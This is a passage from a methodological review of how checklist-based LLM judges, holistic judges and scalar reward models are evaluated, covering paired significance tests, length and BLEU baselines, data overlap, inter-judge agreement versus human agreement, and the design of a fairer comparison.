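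But both methods judged the same pairs, so this calculation isn't quite right. Pairs that both got right, or both got wrong, give no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the pairs where exactly one method was right:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs that only the checklist got right, and c is the number that only ArmoRM got right. A z of at least 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The difference b − c is 18, but b + c depends on how much the methods' errors overlap. If their errors were independent, b + c would be about 153 and z would be 1.5. If the methods mostly failed on the same pairs and b + c were only 60, z would be 2.3. The result is significant if b + c is 84 or less, but we can't calculate b + c from the published totals.

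In some cases the totals are enough. On Chat Hard, Skywork-27B got 410 of the 456 pairs right, 42 more than the checklist. Even if the two methods never failed on the same pair, they would disagree on 134 pairs and z would be 3.6. Skywork-27B's lead is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

Testing many versions of a method and reporting the best score also tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose eight versions each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent mistakes. On 456 pairs, the best of the eight would score about 2.7 points above 80% on average, by luck alone. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of pairs and testing it on another.

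Many papers don't give readers enough information to judge such gaps. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examined 628 papers and found that fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. Only 46% to 67% reported any measure of uncertainty.

Collecting more data doesn't remove a judge's own biases. From 350,000 judgments, Anand estimated how reliably a single judge can rank AI systems by scoring their answers one at a time. Reliability runs from 0 to 1, and its upper limit with unlimited prompts is

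variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from the judge's bias towards particular systems)

With current judges, the limit ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark. It rose to 0.99 when the judge compared answers side by side, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Although these figures are for rankings of whole systems rather than individual preference pairs, they show why researchers should use the same format with and without the checklist and present the answers in both orders.

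### Stronger judges and familiar data

Changing the judge model can affect scores far more than adding a checklist. *RevisEval* (2024), which uses revised versions of answers to help judge them, also tested ordinary holistic judges on Chat Hard. GPT-4o scored 79.2%, 19 points above the smaller GPT-4o-mini's 60.1%.

GPT-4o without a checklist would also have beaten ArmoRM on Chat Hard. The win by the checklist judge, which was nine times ArmoRM's size, is therefore weak evidence for checklists even if it wasn't due to chance.

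The judge also matters when the rubric stays the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with the same medical rubrics but five different judges. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

Scalar reward models have a different advantage because their training data may resemble the test. Lambert and colleagues note that some models with high scores on older preference datasets had trained on other parts of the same datasets. Such a model may have learned the habits of one group of annotators, which helps on that test but not necessarily on others.

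Exact overlap between training and test prompts is easier to detect, but its effect is hard to predict. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its models scored higher after retraining without most of the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, so the overlap had not simply inflated their scores. A test with new prompts and new labels avoids the problem.

How the pairs are built can also favor checklists. For two of the tests in *OpenRubrics*, Liu and colleagues had a model write two answers to each instruction, one that met every constraint and one that broke some. A checklist effectively determined those labels, so a judge that lists and checks the constraints has an advantage. Similarly, JudgeBench's labels record which answer is correct, and RubricBench kept pairs whose appearance was misleading.

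### What length and word overlap can predict

A simple rule that ignores most of an answer's content can reveal how much of a judge's accuracy comes from easy cues. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested two such rules on about 900 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena users. One always picks the longer answer. The other uses BLEU, an old measure of translation quality that counts how many of an answer's word sequences also appear in a reference answer:

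BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. The penalty applies to answers shorter than the reference. An 80-word answer with a 100-word reference has its score multiplied by exp(1 − 100/80), or 0.78. Answers that are too long also tend to score badly, because the extra words have nothing to match.

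Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so Chang and colleagues had other language models write them. When there are several references, a word sequence counts as a match if it appears in any of them.

| Method | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Always pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 76.7% |
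| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B model.)

BLEU came within 3.4 points of a 27-billion-parameter reward model, a gap that could be due to chance with so few pairs. Length alone accounted for over half of the larger reward model's improvement over guessing, although longer answers may also be better.

One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score had the same language labels as the reference and the same figure, 6.1 billion, so both its format and its factual content raised its word overlap. BLEU did worse on maths and reasoning, where correct answers can use very different words.

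BLEU's accuracy depended on which model wrote the reference. With one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, its accuracy exceeded 72%, but with one by the tiny Qwen model, BLEU was less accurate than the length rule. BLEU doesn't use the question, so most of its accuracy comes from the strong models' answers.

The same could be true of checklists that a model writes after reading sample answers. Shen and colleagues' criteria improved sharply when they added samples from a stronger model. Using BLEU to score the answers against those samples would show how much of the accuracy comes from the samples alone. Chang and colleagues also found that BLEU and a reward model together predicted the votes better than either alone, so the two capture partly different information.

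The 74.2% is not directly comparable with scores on PPE, even though PPE's votes also come from Chatbot Arena. Chang and colleagues dropped every pair that users called a tie, along with very short and very long texts. ArmoRM and INF-ORM, two other reward models from 2024, scored 60.6% and 64.2% on PPE's votes. Some of that difference must come from the models, but the filtered pairs were probably easier too.

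Simple baselines can also show that a test is a poor measure of judging ability. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges' marks on individual criteria with human marks. On HelpSteer2, a rule that gave every answer the same marks matched the human marks 60.0% of the time, and only one of the seven judging setups beat it. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scored 68.1%, and no judge did significantly better.

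### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

When human labels are expensive, developers may try to improve a rubric by making several judges agree on its meaning. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed criteria without seeing any human labels. The changes made five judges agree more with each other, but not more with people.

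As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of criteria that had caused less disagreement. The table shows the results on news summaries that experts had rated. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kendall's tau compares the judges' average ratings with the experts'.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
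|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

When Claude rewrote the disputed criteria, the 95% interval for the change in tau ran from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of ordinary dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

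A likely reason is that the editor could not know which meaning the experts intended. If a rubric asks for a "concise" summary, some judges may reward short summaries and others may reward summaries without repetition. Rewriting the criterion to mean "short" makes the judges consistent, but less accurate if the experts meant "without repetition".

Judges can also agree on a clear mistake. Under one medical criterion, an answer passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a trial before the main experiment, two judges passed an answer that consisted entirely of a request for more information. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained why the answer should fail and then marked it as passing.

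Rao and Callison-Burch also found, on each of seven sets of graded human ratings, that the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. On the errors in which a decision model called Jev was most confident, language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote among such judges removes much less error than a majority vote among people who make different mistakes.

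Human labels can help in choosing criteria where agreement among judges does not. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) started with general criteria drawn from preference pairs and kept only those that usually gave the preferred answer a higher mark. Judges' accuracy on new pairs rose from 65.0% to 68.6%. The test used 3,000 pairs from each of four datasets, although the labels in one, UltraFeedback, came from a language model.

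Roy and colleagues also compared six ways of producing a general rubric. The rubric that led to the most agreement among judges was not the best predictor of preferences.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would start every method from the same base model and give the trained methods the same preference pairs. It would test five methods: a scalar reward model, a holistic judge with and without training on the preference labels, and a checklist judge with and without the same training.

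| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Untrained checklist judge and untrained holistic judge | What the checklist adds to a prompted model |
| Trained checklist judge and trained holistic judge | What the checklist adds once both have learned from preferences |
| Trained checklist judge and scalar reward model | Which method makes better use of the same labels |
| Trained and untrained checklist judges | What the preference labels add |

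Kawabata and Sugawara made the second of these comparisons, using labels from a language model, but did not include a scalar reward model. Ye and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a holistic judge on the same labels but did not include a checklist judge. None of the earlier experiments combined these controls with new human labels.

The test prompts should be a random sample of ordinary requests, written after the models' training data was collected. Misleading pairs are worth testing too, but researchers should report those results separately. If the checklist's writer sees sample answers, the holistic judge should see them as well. Both judges should compare the answers in the same format and in both orders. The results should also include scores for the length rule and, where reference answers exist, BLEU.

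Annotators should choose the answer they prefer before seeing any criteria, because the LMUnit study suggests that answering criteria first can change their choice. Several people should judge at least some of the pairs independently. Their agreement gives an estimate of the highest score a method can be expected to reach, and it separates pairs with a clear favorite from those that are a matter of taste.

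The number of pairs needed depends on how often two methods choose different answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, the test needs about

n = 7.84 × (share of pairs where the methods disagree) / (difference in accuracy)²

If two methods disagree on 25% of pairs and one is 3 percentage points more accurate, a test with perfect labels needs about 2,200 pairs to detect the difference. If annotators agree only 65% of the time, the measured difference shrinks, and the test needs about 7,300 pairs with one label each, or about 4,000 pairs if each label is the majority choice of three people.

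For 4,000 pairs, collecting one label per pair takes 4,000 judgments, while collecting three takes 12,000. But how often people disagree can be measured only on pairs with more than one label. A sensible compromise is to collect one label for most pairs and five for a random sample of a few hundred.

Researchers should report how many pairs each method judged correctly, judged wrongly and tied. They should also publish each method's verdict on every pair, so that others can apply a different tie rule, run a paired test or check whether two methods fail on the same pairs.
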